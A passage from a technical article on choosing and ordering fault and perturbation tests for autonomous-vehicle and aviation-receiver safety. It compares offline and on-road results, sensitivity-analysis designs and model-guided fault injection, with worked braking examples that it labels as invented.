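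At the last level, the researchers injected the remaining perturbations into live sensor data while the car drove itself. They started at the highest severity and tried lower grades only after a failure. Based on the listed outcomes, this took about 72 runs for the camera, compared with 180 to test all five grades.

This saving relies on weaker grades being no more harmful than the highest one, and the study's recordings cast some doubt on that. One perturbation, which draws outlines over the image, caused larger steering errors at its lower grades. The car completed the route at the highest grade, so nobody drove it at the lower ones. A tester could use the recordings to spot such cases and begin with the grade with the largest offline effect.

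The results on the road disagreed with the recordings in both directions.

| Perturbation | Average effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the camera | Squared steering error of 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest grade |
| High-pass filter on the camera image | Squared steering error of 0.10 | Collision at the highest grade, after 96% of the route |
| Randomly thinned LiDAR points | 74% of detections kept | Completed the route at the highest grade |
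| Impulse noise in the LiDAR points | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three grades |

So the one-sided pattern from 2019 does not always hold. A large component error can be harmless, as it was with the stop signs, and a small one can precede a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles briefly disappear and reappear in the LiDAR data from real runs, and they suspect that this prevented the planner from settling on a stable path. In the stop-sign study, the tracker bridged such gaps. Whether this kind of error is dangerous can therefore depend on the software that receives it.

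The study also measures the agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.56 between steering error on the recording and failure on the road, and 0.40 for lost LiDAR detections. None of the five worst camera conditions on the recording were among the five worst on the road.

That last result deserves little weight because the study lists only one outcome for each perturbation and grade, so each condition appears to have a failure rate of either 0 or 1. More than 30 camera conditions would then tie for worst, and any top five would depend on how the ties were broken.

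### One run, one street, 20 km/h

The study's main weakness is that it tested each perturbation in only one run. In a separate experiment, the researchers drove the camera system three times in each of several real weather conditions. On a wet road, it left the road once, hit something once and completed the route once. If results under the perturbations vary as much, some entries in the table above could change in a second run. The broad mismatch is more reliable than any one entry because it appears across many perturbations and with both sensors.

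The car also drove on only one street, 450 m long, at a constant 20 km/h. Failures clustered at particular places, such as the curves and the parked cars, so a different street could produce a different ranking. The camera network had trained on the same street, which may have made it look more robust than it would be elsewhere.

A perturbation's effect can depend heavily on the vehicle's speed. The hypothetical car's braking distance would be about 2 m at 20 km/h, compared with 25 m at 72 km/h (20 m/s). In the stop-sign study, one redesigned pattern caused no violations at 25 mph, but caused them in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in all runs at 35 mph. A tester who ranks perturbations at one speed should retest at least the highest- and lowest-ranked ones at another.

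There is still little evidence about effects on the whole system. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with 9,748 search results and ended with 21 papers they considered highly relevant.

### When a component test is worth using

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) concluded that recorded data could not reduce the cost of closed-loop testing, because it found no way to identify the situations in which the recordings were as accurate as closed-loop testing. A first filter can be less accurate, since it only has to move failures earlier in the test order, and the individual outcomes in the 2026 study show that it sometimes can.

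Of the 36 camera perturbations tested on the road, 15 caused a failure at one or more grades. Sorting the 36 by their average error on the recording puts 13 of those 15 in the upper half. A tester with time for only 18 perturbations would have found 13 harmful ones by testing the upper half, but only 7 or 8 on average by choosing at random. The same sorting was almost useless for the LiDAR. Of the 20 LiDAR perturbations tested on the road, 16 caused failures, nine in the upper half and seven in the lower.

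The camera filter worked for ordering the tests, but it would have been a bad reason to cancel any, because the lower half included the high-pass filter test that ended in a collision. A tester can run the perturbations with large component errors first and reserve some runs for those with small errors.

The choice of measure also matters. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for different driving systems. A system's average distance from the recorded human path predicted its closed-loop score poorly, with a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems. A combined score for collisions, staying on the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90 across eight, but its collision part alone had a correlation of only 0.45. The samples are small and compare driving systems rather than perturbations. The closed-loop score also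 penalises slow driving, so it does not measure safety alone.

Several researchers have tried to make the component measure account for danger. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks that a collision is physically possible, then weights each error by the effort the car would need to avoid it. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes a detection score and compares it with collision rates in closed-loop simulation. For the stop signs, a simple improvement would be to count how often the detector misses the sign in enough consecutive frames to make the tracker drop it before the car has to brake.

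Whichever measure the tester chooses, they can check whether it works with a small trial on the actual system. In the invented campaign, the tester could take ten perturbations with large component errors and ten with small ones and run each once on the bench, using 20 of the 300 runs. If the margins are clearly smaller in the group with large errors, the filter is worth using. If the two groups look alike, as they nearly did for the LiDAR, the tester should drop the filter and keep the 20 margins as ordinary results.

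Even a good filter can compare only perturbations that pass through the component it measures. In the braking example, a delayed brake command causes no perception error, because the delay occurs after the perception software has finished. A ranking by perception error would put the delay last, however much of the margin it used up. To compare the delay with a range offset or an altered image, the tester has to measure how much each one reduces the whole system's margin.

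## Ranking inputs by sensitivity tests

The simplest way to compare a late brake command with other perturbations is to apply one at a time, leave every other input alone, and record how much of the safety margin disappears. For the invented car, this gives:

| Perturbation | Margin (m) | Margin lost (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 0 |
| Speed reads 1 m/s low | 0.26 | 2.74 |
| Brake command arrives 0.1 s late | 1.00 | 2.00 |
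| Range reads 1 m long | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The speed figure comes from the trigger formula. If the reading is 19 m/s but the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the controller brakes when the obstacle is 0.3 × 19 + 19²/16 + 3 = 31.26 m away, and the car needs 31 m to stop.

The car passes all three tests, but we can predict from the losses which pairs of perturbations will make it fail. The losses add up in this car because each perturbation uses up a fixed length of road, regardless of the others. The speed error and the delay together leave 3 − 2.74 − 2.00 = −1.74 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s. The speed error and the range error leave −0.74 m. The delay and the range error leave exactly zero, which is a failure under the plan.

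Testing each of the twelve inputs at one level takes 13 runs, including the baseline, but the ranking depends on the levels chosen. If the speed read only 0.5 m/s low, the loss would be 1.38 m, and the delay would rank first. If the range read 2 m long, which is the plan's limit, it would tie with the delay. The comparison is fairest when the tester sets each input to its perturbation limit, because it then uses the worst case the plan allows for each input.

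Noise can also change the order. Suppose the margin varies between repeated runs of the same test with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The margins for the speed error and the delay differ by only 0.74 m, so comparing one run of each would put them in the wrong order about 15% of the time.

### A second range sensor

Now suppose the designers remove the camera check, add a second range sensor, and make the controller use the shorter of the two readings. Without the check, the plan allows each sensor an error of up to 8 m.

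| | Sensor B accurate | Sensor B reads 8 m long |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor A accurate** | 3 m | 3 m |
| **Sensor A reads 8 m long** | 3 m | −5 m |

If one sensor overestimates the distance to an obstacle, the controller uses the other one and the margin stays at 3 m. If both overestimate it, the car starts braking 26 m from the obstacle but needs 31 m to avoid it.

When two sensors back each other up, one-at-a-time testing ranks both at the bottom, level with inputs that have no effect. Trying 300 different errors in sensor A would not change this, because none would reduce the safety margin while sensor B stayed accurate. Designers fit the second sensor so that a single fault does no harm, and a single-fault test can only confirm that this works. It misses cases where one cause, such as heavy spray, affects both sensors at once.

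The tester has to perturb both sensors in the same run to find the failure. The twelve inputs, including the second sensor, form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so testing each input alone and every pair takes 79 runs, including the baseline.

One extra run with all twelve perturbations can show whether it is worth searching for combinations that matter. Suppose that the speed error, the delay and the two sensors are the only inputs that matter. If their individual losses simply added up, the run would leave a margin of 3 − 2.74 − 2.00 = −1.74 m. The actual margin would be −9.74 m. From the 8 m difference, the tester can infer that some combination matters, but not which one.

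*Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) reviews a design that takes 2k + 2 runs for k inputs, or 26 runs for twelve inputs. The tester runs the baseline, each perturbation alone, all the perturbations together, and all but one of them, leaving out each in turn. This gives two losses for each input.

| Input | Loss when added to the unperturbed car (m) | Loss when added to all the others (m) |
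|---|---|---|
| Range sensor A, 8 m long | 0 | 8.00 |
| Range sensor B, 8 m long | 0 | 8.00 |
| Speed, 1 m/s low | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Brake command, 0.1 s late | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Ranking by the larger of the two losses, which is equivalent to the index that Woods and Lewis give, puts the sensors first.

Even this design can fail. Suppose the car has three range sensors and the controller uses the middle reading. If only one sensor is wrong, the middle reading is still correct. If all three read 8 m too long, correcting one leaves the middle reading 8 m too long. Both losses are therefore zero for every sensor, and the only sign of a problem is the unexplained 8 m in the run with every input perturbed.

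The design also tests only the two ends of each input's range. The car's camera check discards a range error of 2.5 m, so a tester who compared only 0 and 2.5 m would wrongly conclude that range errors are harmless. Similarly, when Woods and Lewis altered one of their test functions so that it depended on the squares of two inputs, the design no longer identified those inputs.

### Morris trajectories

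Morris's method, published in 1991, measures each input's effect from several random starting points. The tester starts with a random combination of perturbations, changes one input, runs the test, changes another, and continues until every input has changed once. This sequence is called a trajectory, and it takes k + 1 runs. Each step gives an elementary effect, which is the change in the result divided by the size of the step:

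EEᵢ = [Y(x + Δeᵢ) − Y(x)] / Δ

Here Y is the safety margin and x is the current setting of all the inputs, each scaled so that 0 means no perturbation and 1 means the perturbation limit. Δ is the step, and eᵢ indicates that only input i changes. After r trajectories, the tester calculates

μ*ᵢ = (|EEᵢ⁽¹⁾| + … + |EEᵢ⁽ʳ⁾|) / r

and σᵢ, the standard deviation of the same r effects. A large μ* means that the input matters, and a large σ means that its effect depends on its own level or on the other inputs. The method takes r(k + 1) runs, so five trajectories for twelve inputs take 65.

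The braking example is simplest if each input is either off or at its limit. The delay has an effect of 2 m from every starting point, so its μ* is 2 and its σ is 0. Range sensor A has an effect of 8 m if sensor B is already wrong and no effect if B is accurate. Since the starting points are random, each case comes up about half the time, which gives an average μ* of 4 and a σ of about 4. Both sensors therefore tend to rank above the speed error. Five trajectories have a (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, chance of all missing a particular sensor's effect. The chance is the same for each of the three sensors in the middle-reading example, where the 26-run design failed.

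A large σ does not show which other input is involved in an interaction. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) repeats Morris's warning that the method cannot distinguish an interaction from a non-linear effect of a single input. The tester can look for other inputs that were perturbed whenever the effect was large, then test the suspected pair on its own.

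There is no agreed number of trajectories. Woods and Lewis report that Morris used 3 or 4 and that later authors discuss 10 to 50, while *The Uranie platform* (2018) gives 5 to 10 as usual practice. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) uses 20 trajectories for seven inputs, or 160 runs for each condition tested. *Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025) notes that μ* is an average, so its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trajectories. Halving the error from 5 trajectories would take 20, which would use 260 of the 300 runs.

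Woods and Lewis compared several methods on two mathematical functions with 20 inputs each. Six inputs mattered in one function and ten in the other.

| Method | Runs | Found in the function with 6 active inputs | Found in the function with 10 active inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 2 trajectories | 42 | 3 | 8 |
| Morris, 4 trajectories | 84 | 5 | 10 |
| Morris, 10 trajectories | 210 | 5 | 10 |
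| The 2k + 2 design, 5% threshold | 42 | 5 | 6 |
| The 2k + 2 design, 1% threshold | 42 | 6 | 10 |

None of these tests flagged an inactive input. The 2k + 2 design did surprisingly well for so few runs, but only with the lower threshold, and a tester would not know in advance which threshold was right. Woods and Lewis also explain that both functions happened to suit this design. Their results come from noise-free functions, so tests on a hardware bench would probably need more runs for the same accuracy.

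Random starting points perturb about half the inputs, so many runs end in a collision. The invented car crashes in 7 of the 16 on-off combinations of the speed error, the delay and the two sensor perturbations. If the car crashes both before and after an input is changed, the change appears to have no effect unless the bench records margins below zero.

*An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* discards an elementary effect if either of its two runs has been flagged as invalid. Each run except the first and last in a trajectory is used to compute two effects, so one injector fault can remove both.

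### Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in the result comes from each input. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, give the first-order index as

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To find the numerator, the tester fixes input i, averages the margin over all values of the other inputs, and calculates how much this average varies as input i changes. The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

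Sₜᵢ = Sᵢ + (all interaction terms that include i)

If only the two range sensors vary and each is wrong half the time, the margin is −5 m in a quarter of cases and 3 m in the rest, so its variance is 8² × ¼ × ¾ = 12. The average margin is 3 m when sensor A is accurate and −1 m when it is wrong. The variance of those two averages is 4, so sensor A's first-order index is 4/12, or one third. Sensor B's is also one third, and the interaction between the sensors accounts for the remaining third. Each sensor's total index is therefore two thirds.

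The result changes if faults are rare. If each sensor is wrong only 5% of the time, the first-order index drops to about 5% and the total index rises to about 95%. A tester who calculated only first-order indices would again rank the sensors low, much as in one-at-a-time testing, because sensor B is nearly always accurate.

A standard design estimates both indices in N(k + 2) runs, where N is the size of the starting sample. With N = 500 and twelve inputs, this takes 500 × 14 = 7,000 runs, more than 23 times the hardware budget. Even a starting sample of 500 may be too small, since estimating one input's index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs, according to Iooss and Lemaître. *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) describes Sobol indices as the gold standard but uses Morris's method because it is more feasible.

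A surrogate is a fast model, fitted to earlier runs, that can reduce the number of further runs needed by predicting their results. Iooss and Lemaître fitted one to 100 runs of a flood model with five inputs and calculated the sensitivity indices from its predictions. The indices were within about 17% of those calculated from 70 million runs of the original model. However, flood costs in that model mostly change smoothly, and a controller that switches between sensors may be harder to approximate.

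The standard indices also assume that the inputs vary independently. Two sensors that are each wrong 5% of the time are both wrong 0.25% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 5% of the time if spray causes all the errors and always affects both sensors. In the second case, the tester would do better to treat spray as a single input.

Finally, an input can account for much of the variance in the margin without being dangerous. An input that moved the margin between 3 m and 20 m would have a large index but never bring the car close to the obstacle. Iooss and Lemaître treat the probability of crossing a threshold as a separate quantity that needs its own methods.

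### Testing inputs in groups

If most inputs are harmless, the tester can rule out several with one run. Sequential bifurcation perturbs a group of inputs together and splits it only if the margin falls. Woods and Lewis advise placing the inputs that seem most important at the end of the list, where the smaller groups are. Suppose that, in the original car with one range sensor, inputs 1 to 9 are harmless and inputs 10, 11 and 12 are the range error, the delay and the speed error.

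| Run | Inputs perturbed | Margin (m) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3.00 | Baseline |
| 2 | 1–12 | −2.74 | At least one input matters |
| 3 | 1–8 | 3.00 | Inputs 1–8 are harmless |
| 4 | 1–10 | 2.00 | Input 9 or 10 costs 1 m |
| 5 | 1–9 | 3.00 | Input 10 costs 1 m |
| 6 | 1–11 | 0.00 | Input 11 costs 2 m, and input 12 costs 2.74 m |

Six runs give the same ranking as 13. If every input mattered, the procedure would need all 13, so on a bench without noise it never takes more runs than testing one input at a time.

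Testing perturbations in groups assumes that they all push the margin in the same direction. If the speed reads 1 m/s high instead of low, the car brakes early and gains 2.86 m of margin. If a group contained that error and the 0.1 s delay, the margin would still increase by 0.86 m, and the tester would wrongly discard both. Testers can usually avoid this by choosing the direction of each perturbation that should reduce the margin.

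With two redundant sensors, the procedure attributes the loss to whichever comes later in the list. It discards sensor A, because perturbing it changes nothing while sensor B is accurate, and then assigns all 8 m to sensor B. But a follow-up test that perturbs only sensor B shows no loss. Woods and Lewis describe a remedy that repeats each run with the perturbed and unperturbed inputs swapped. The swapped runs assign the 8 m to sensor A, and the disagreement shows that the sensors interact.

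Another way to combine inputs is a Plackett–Burman design, which perturbs each input in half of the runs and balances the combinations so that the tester can compare the average margin with and without each perturbation. Twelve runs are enough for 11 inputs, and 16 are enough for 12. Every run contributes to every estimate, which reduces the effect of noise. If single margins have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a loss of margin estimated from 16 runs has a standard error of 0.25 m, compared with 0.71 m for the difference between two single runs.

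In this design, the two range sensors would each show an average loss of 4 m, but their interaction would also distort the other estimates. In the 12-run version, a third of each interaction is added to or subtracted from the estimate for every input outside that interaction. Each harmless input would therefore appear to gain or lose 1.33 m, which is more than the real effect of the 1 m range error in the original car. The design is good for discovering that the sensors matter but less reliable for ranking the other inputs.

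Using even fewer runs is risky. Woods and Lewis tried a 16-run design on their function with 20 inputs, ten of them active. It identified six of the active inputs, but also flagged nine of the ten inactive ones.

At 20 minutes per run, the main choices for the invented campaign compare as follows.

| Design for 12 inputs | Runs | Bench hours | Result for two redundant sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 13 | 4.3 | Misses both |
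| Sequential bifurcation | 6 to 13 | 2 to 4.3 | Finds one, unless the tester adds mirror runs |
| Plackett–Burman | 16 | 5.3 | Finds both, but may distort other estimates |
| Baseline, all, each alone, each left out | 26 | 8.7 | Finds both |
| Morris, 5 trajectories | 65 | 21.7 | Finds both in about 94% of campaigns |
| Every input alone and in pairs | 79 | 26.3 | Finds both and identifies the pair |
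| Sobol, N = 500 | 7,000 | 2,333 | Finds both, at 23 times the budget |

For this campaign, the 26-run design is a sensible start. If the loss with every input perturbed at once agrees with the sum of the separate losses, the tester can use the ranking and save the remaining runs. If it doesn't, five Morris trajectories would bring the total to 91 runs, or 30% of the budget.

### 900 hours on a navigation receiver

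A recent project applies sensitivity ranking to real embedded hardware. Haag, Prun and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Guided Fuzz Testing for Aviation GNSS Receiver*, propose a way to test the satellite-navigation receivers that aircraft use. Their workflow has five stages:

1. Run the receiver with normal signals to get a reference, then try a wide variety of altered inputs.
2. Measure how strongly each input affects the outputs, and rank the inputs.
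3. Concentrate on the highest-ranked inputs, changing one at a time.
4. Search the outputs automatically for sudden steps, gradual ramps and brief peaks.
5. Compare these events with the reference run, have experts assess them, and use the results to adjust the ranking.

The ranking in stage 2 uses two formulas. For input j and output i, the relative change is

Δᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = |Yᵢᵗᵉˢᵗ⁽ʲ⁾ − Yᵢʳᵉᶠ| / (|Yᵢʳᵉᶠ| + ε)

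where Yʳᵉᶠ is the output in the reference run, Yᵗᵉˢᵗ is the output with the input perturbed, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The input's weight is the average over all m outputs:

wⱼ = (Δ₁⁽ʲ⁾ + … + Δₘ⁽ʲ⁾) / m

In a pilot study, a signal simulator sent a receiver GPS signals and the correction messages that a satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS) broadcasts to improve accuracy. The researchers varied one message field at a time, trying about 100 to 300 values per field and repeating each 3 to 5 times. This took 27 to 70 hours per field and roughly 900 hours in total.

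The published scores cover two fields, on a scale from 0 to 10. A bound on satellite ranging error scored 10 for its effect on the receiver's protection levels (its estimated maximum position errors), 5 for satellite geometry and 8 for navigation state, with a weight of 8. An integrity indicator scored 9, 2 and 7 on the same measures, with a weight of 6. Haag and colleagues label these scores illustrative and describe the workflow as a research agenda rather than a finished prototype. They still plan to test whether the ranking makes fault-finding more efficient, so the study so far supports only the feasibility of the measurements.

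### Weak points in the weight formula

Averaging can hide a serious effect on one output. Suppose a receiver has ten monitored outputs. An input that doubles the position error and changes nothing else gets a weight of 0.1. An input that changes every output by a harmless 15% gets 0.15 and ranks higher. The weights also depend on which outputs the tester records, since logging two nearly identical outputs counts the same effect twice. Ranking by the largest relative change would avoid the averaging problem, but the tester would still have to choose a scale.

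The formula also ignores direction. When it is applied to the braking margin alone, a speed reading that is 1 m/s too low scores 2.74/3 = 0.91, and one that is 1 m/s too high scores 2.86/3 = 0.95. The formula therefore ranks the error that makes the car stop earlier above the one that nearly causes a collision.

Reference values near zero cause the worst distortion. Before the invented car reaches its trigger point, its normal deceleration is 0. If a perturbation causes a barely noticeable deceleration of 0.05 m/s² and ε is 0.001, the relative change is 50, far larger than the 0.91 for the speed error. Making ε ten times larger would reduce the 50 to 5, even though the car's behavior would be the same. Dividing by the distance between the reference value and the value that counts as failure would be better. For the needless-braking requirement, that distance is 2 m/s², so the relative change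 becomes 0.025.

Categorical outputs need separate treatment. If software numbers its navigation states from 1 to 5, a change from state 1 to 2 counts as 100% and one from 4 to 5 as 25%, only because of the numbering. Haag and colleagues acknowledge that their outputs mix categories with continuous measures, and they also let experts set the weights by judgement or with other statistics.

The weight depends on the range tested, as does the one-at-a-time ranking of the braking inputs. This matters a great deal for SBAS messages, whose fields allow much larger corrections than a receiver normally needs. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* estimates that false corrections could create position errors of up to 32 km on L1, the older of two signal frequencies, and 6 km on L5. A test limited to values close to normal could rank such a field as harmless.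 Haag and colleagues also do not specify how to combine the results from 100 to 300 values into one weight. Taking the maximum would preserve a failure caused by a single value out of 200, which averaging would nearly erase.

Varying one field at a time can miss interactions between fields, as in the car with two range sensors. An earlier paper, *Investigation on New Fuzzing Techniques to Address Navigation System Testing*, describes how a particular value in one field can make a receiver keep using an integrity indicator from another field after it should have expired. Altering the indicator might therefore do little harm alone but more when the tester also alters the field that controls its expiry. Haag and colleagues recommend occasional broader sampling in case a low-weight input matters, which requires setting aside some test runs for inputs chosen without the ranking.

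### Whether the hours fit

Haag and colleagues report a set-up time of 15 minutes for each run. The smallest test of one field, with 100 values and 3 repetitions, has 300 runs. Setting up each run separately would take 75 hours, more than the reported maximum of 70. The largest test, with 300 values and 5 repetitions, would take 375 hours for set-up alone.

The figures make sense only if many values share one set-up. If 27 hours covers the smallest test and 70 hours the largest, each value takes between 2.8 and 5.4 minutes. Sharing a set-up is plausible because the earlier paper's simulator accepts a series of changes to the broadcast messages, but neither paper confirms that the pilot study worked this way.

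Sharing a set-up between tests saves time, but one test can then affect the next. If a receiver keeps an old integrity indicator, a failure at one value may be due to the previous value. A tester who shares set-ups should try the values in a different random order in each repetition, and rerun any test that gives a surprising result from a fresh start.

Even at these faster rates, measuring a field thoroughly takes many hours. The 900 hours would cover between 13 and 33 fields, and the hypothetical laboratory's 100 hours would cover three at most. For 20 fields, five Morris trajectories would need 5 × 21 = 105 runs, or 35 hours at 20 minutes each. They would test far fewer values of each field and could miss a narrow range of dangerous values, but they would leave 65 hours to search the fields that matter.

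## Ranking faults with a model of how errors spread

Most sensitivity tests need at least one run for each input, and the number grows quickly if the timing of a fault matters too. If each of the invented car's twelve inputs could go wrong at any of 100 moments in a drive, testing every case once would take 1,200 runs, four times the budget. A tester who knows how data flows through the system can instead calculate where an error would spread, then test only the faults predicted to be dangerous.

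*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presents an early example, DriveFI, a tool for testing self-driving software. DriveFI injects wrong values into the software, such as a throttle command that jumps to its maximum for one camera frame.

### From a wrong value to a predicted margin

DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables pointing to it. Jha and colleagues based the arrows on the architecture of the driving software. The software's record of surrounding objects feeds the planner, the planner's raw commands feed a controller that smooths them, and the smoothed throttle, brake and steering commands change the car's motion. Other arrows connect variables at one moment to variables at the next.

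The researchers then estimated the strength of each arrow from simulated drives. They assumed each variable follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables pointing to it. Some variables hardly change in normal driving, so the training data also included drives with random faults, each injected 20 to 50 times.

The tester represents a fault f as an intervention, do(f), which fixes the faulty variable at its wrong value and removes the arrows leading into it. Suppose a car is 34 m from an obstacle but its range sensor reads 36 m. Under the intervention, the true distance stays at 34 m while the controller acts on 36 m and brakes too late. If the tester instead entered the reading as ordinary evidence, the network would infer that the obstacle is about 36 m away, and the fault would look harmless.

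The full procedure has five steps:

1. Simulate a drive without faults and record every variable in each frame.
2. Choose a frame and a fault, and intervene on the faulty variable. Variables that the fault cannot affect keep their recorded values.
3. Predict the car's speed, position and heading at the next time step, about 0.13 s later.
4. Calculate the safety margin from that predicted state.
5. If the margin was positive without the fault and is zero or less with it, run the fault in the simulator.

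The margin is

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance to the nearest object in the car's path and d_stop is the distance the car needs to stop at its maximum comfortable deceleration. Jha and colleagues calculate it both along and across the road, and they count the lane edges as objects. Unlike the margin in the braking example, which is the gap at the end of a complete run, δ is a forecast made at one moment.

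In one example, another driver cuts in front of a car travelling at 33.5 m/s, reducing δ from 20 m to 2 m. DriveFI then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. To see why the timing matters, suppose the fault adds 0.6 m/s and the car can brake at 8 m/s² (both figures are invented). The stopping distance grows by about 2.5 m, which would be harmless if δ were still 20 m but is enough to cause a collision when δ is 2 m.

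### 561 faults out of 295,200

Jha and colleagues applied the method to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in three simulated urban drives. They used 41 fault types, each a particular variable with a particular wrong value, and could inject each one in any of a drive's 2,400 frames. That gives 98,400 candidates per drive. At 9 minutes per run, testing all of them would take

98,400 × 9 / (60 × 24) = 615 days.

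DriveFI selected 561 faults across the three drives in less than four hours. When the researchers ran them, 460 caused a hazard, a precision of 82%. The hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 frames.

A hazard meant coming within 1 m of an obstacle or drifting more than 0.8 m from the centre of the lane. A plan that counted only contact as failure, like the one for the invented car, might have confirmed fewer hazards. In the one Apollo drive the study shows in detail, the median closest distance under the selected faults was 0.32 m.

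The study reports a 3,690-fold acceleration, which is 615 days (14,760 hours) divided by 4 hours. However, the 615 days cover one drive and the 561 faults come from three. The 4 hours also leave out about 54 hours spent running the selected faults. Correcting both gives

3 × 14,760 / (4 + 54) ≈ 763.

The training runs reduce the ratio further. If 20 to 50 injections for each of the 41 fault types were enough, training would add 820 to 2,050 runs, and the ratio would fall to between about 120 and 245. The run time is also uncertain, because the study elsewhere puts the exhaustive search at 272 days, implying about 4 minutes per run. Even then, the method would be about 100 times faster than testing everything.

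DriveFI's recall is unknown because nobody ran the other 294,639 candidate faults. If one in 1,000 of those is hazardous, DriveFI missed about 295 hazards and its recall is 61%. At one in 100, its recall falls to 14%. Ruling out even the lower rate with 95% confidence would have required running about 3,000 randomly chosen faults from the unselected set and finding no hazards.

### The 5,000 random injections

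Jha and colleagues contrast these results with 5,000 random injections, which they say found no safety hazards. Most of those injections are a poor comparison. In 2,400 of them, the researchers flipped bits in the graphics processor running a different driving system, NVIDIA's DriveAV, on simulated motorways. Only 1.9% of those flips changed a command to the throttle, brake or steering, and another 7.35% made the software crash or hang. The selected faults had an advantage because they overwrote a software output directly.

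The other random injections altered software outputs, but they covered both driving systems and included faults lasting 10 to 100 frames. The fair comparison would be with single-frame faults in the three Apollo drives, but the study does not report how many of the injections were of that kind. The claim of no hazards holds only for single-frame faults. In one run, 30 consecutive frames of maximum throttle left the car without enough time to stop.

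Even a perfectly matched random campaign could easily have found no hazards. The 460 confirmed hazards make up one in every 642 candidates, so if there are no others, a tester choosing at random would need about 1,900 runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

A better test of the network would be to compare it with a simpler rule that needs no network, such as injecting faults whenever the margin is small. The published totals give only a rough idea of how well such a rule could do, because it might not pick the same 68 critical frames. Those frames contain 68 × 41 = 2,788 candidates, of which at least 460 are hazardous, so choosing at random within them would succeed at least 16% of the time, compared with about 0.16% across all frames. Most of the improvement therefore comes from choosing the right moment, which raises the success rate about 100-fold. Choosing the right fault then raises it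 about fivefold, to 82%.

The balance is different for faults that last. A flipped bit in a stored weight, for example, affects every later frame. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped pairs of bits in the neural network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. There are more than 53 billion possible pairs, so they used simulation to compare ways of choosing among them.

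One method ranked the network's weights by their importance to the accuracy of its predicted path. Random bit flips among the top 20 weights made the car follow too closely in only 3% of runs. Zhao and colleagues then chose, from the 100 most important weights, the bits whose flips moved the predicted path furthest in a dangerous direction, such as too far forward. That raised the rate to 31%. When they also timed the fault for a dangerous moment, such as when the car was closing on a vehicle less than 2.5 seconds ahead, the rate rose to 42%.

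Randomly chosen bits caused close following in 0.5% of runs, whether the timing of the faults was chosen or random. This comparison probably understates the value of timing, because the "random" times already came from a part of the drive when the car was fast and close to other traffic. But the importance score did badly even with these favourable times, which suggests that a ranking needs to measure movement towards a hazard rather than general loss of accuracy.

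### The same fault in a different manoeuvre

DriveFI's selections varied greatly between drives. In the first urban drive, the other vehicles stayed in a different lane and the tool found no critical faults. In the other two, it selected faults that deleted a pedestrian just as the software first registered one, or accelerated the car just as it began to brake. In bends with no vehicle ahead, it selected faults in the lane markings or steering. It never selected 56% of the fault types.

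Tests on embedded hardware show a similar dependence. *ADDT* (2025) presents a platform for finding hidden faults in self-driving systems. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes the platform's hardware-in-the-loop bench and reports how often the simulated car completed its task when the system lost some camera frames.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
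| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Taking a sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Losing 2% of frames while overtaking caused a failure in 12.5% of runs, more than twice the rate for losing 10% while following a vehicle. Ranking these cases by the size of the fault would put them in the wrong order. The smallest differences in the table mean little, since the percentages match counts out of 240 runs, and a 99.6% completion rate would then mean a single failure. A failure here is an uncompleted task, not necessarily a collision.

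The ranking of software modules was more stable than the ranking of individual faults. When the researchers flipped bits during computation, faults in the control software generally did the most harm, followed by planning and then perception. The size of the effects depended on the manoeuvre, with planning faults mattering more in overtaking and control faults more in sharp bends. A tester could reasonably use the same module order for a new manoeuvre, but would need to rank the individual faults again.

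FaultGene is a language model that writes test scenarios from a description of a fault. Overtaking was also the most sensitive manoeuvre in its scenarios, but this is weak confirmation because Yuan and Kurdahi, who had both worked on ADDT, trained it on scenarios they had corrected against ADDT runs. They estimate that it cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes for each type of fault. For a campaign with 20 fault types and 1,000 runs, the total time falls only from 440 hours to 203, since the runs still take 200 hours. The tester also still has to choose which tests to run first.

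### Inputs that make the software late

A missed deadline is a failure in an embedded system even if the late answer is correct. The input itself can delay a brake command, because a crowded scene may give the software more objects to process.

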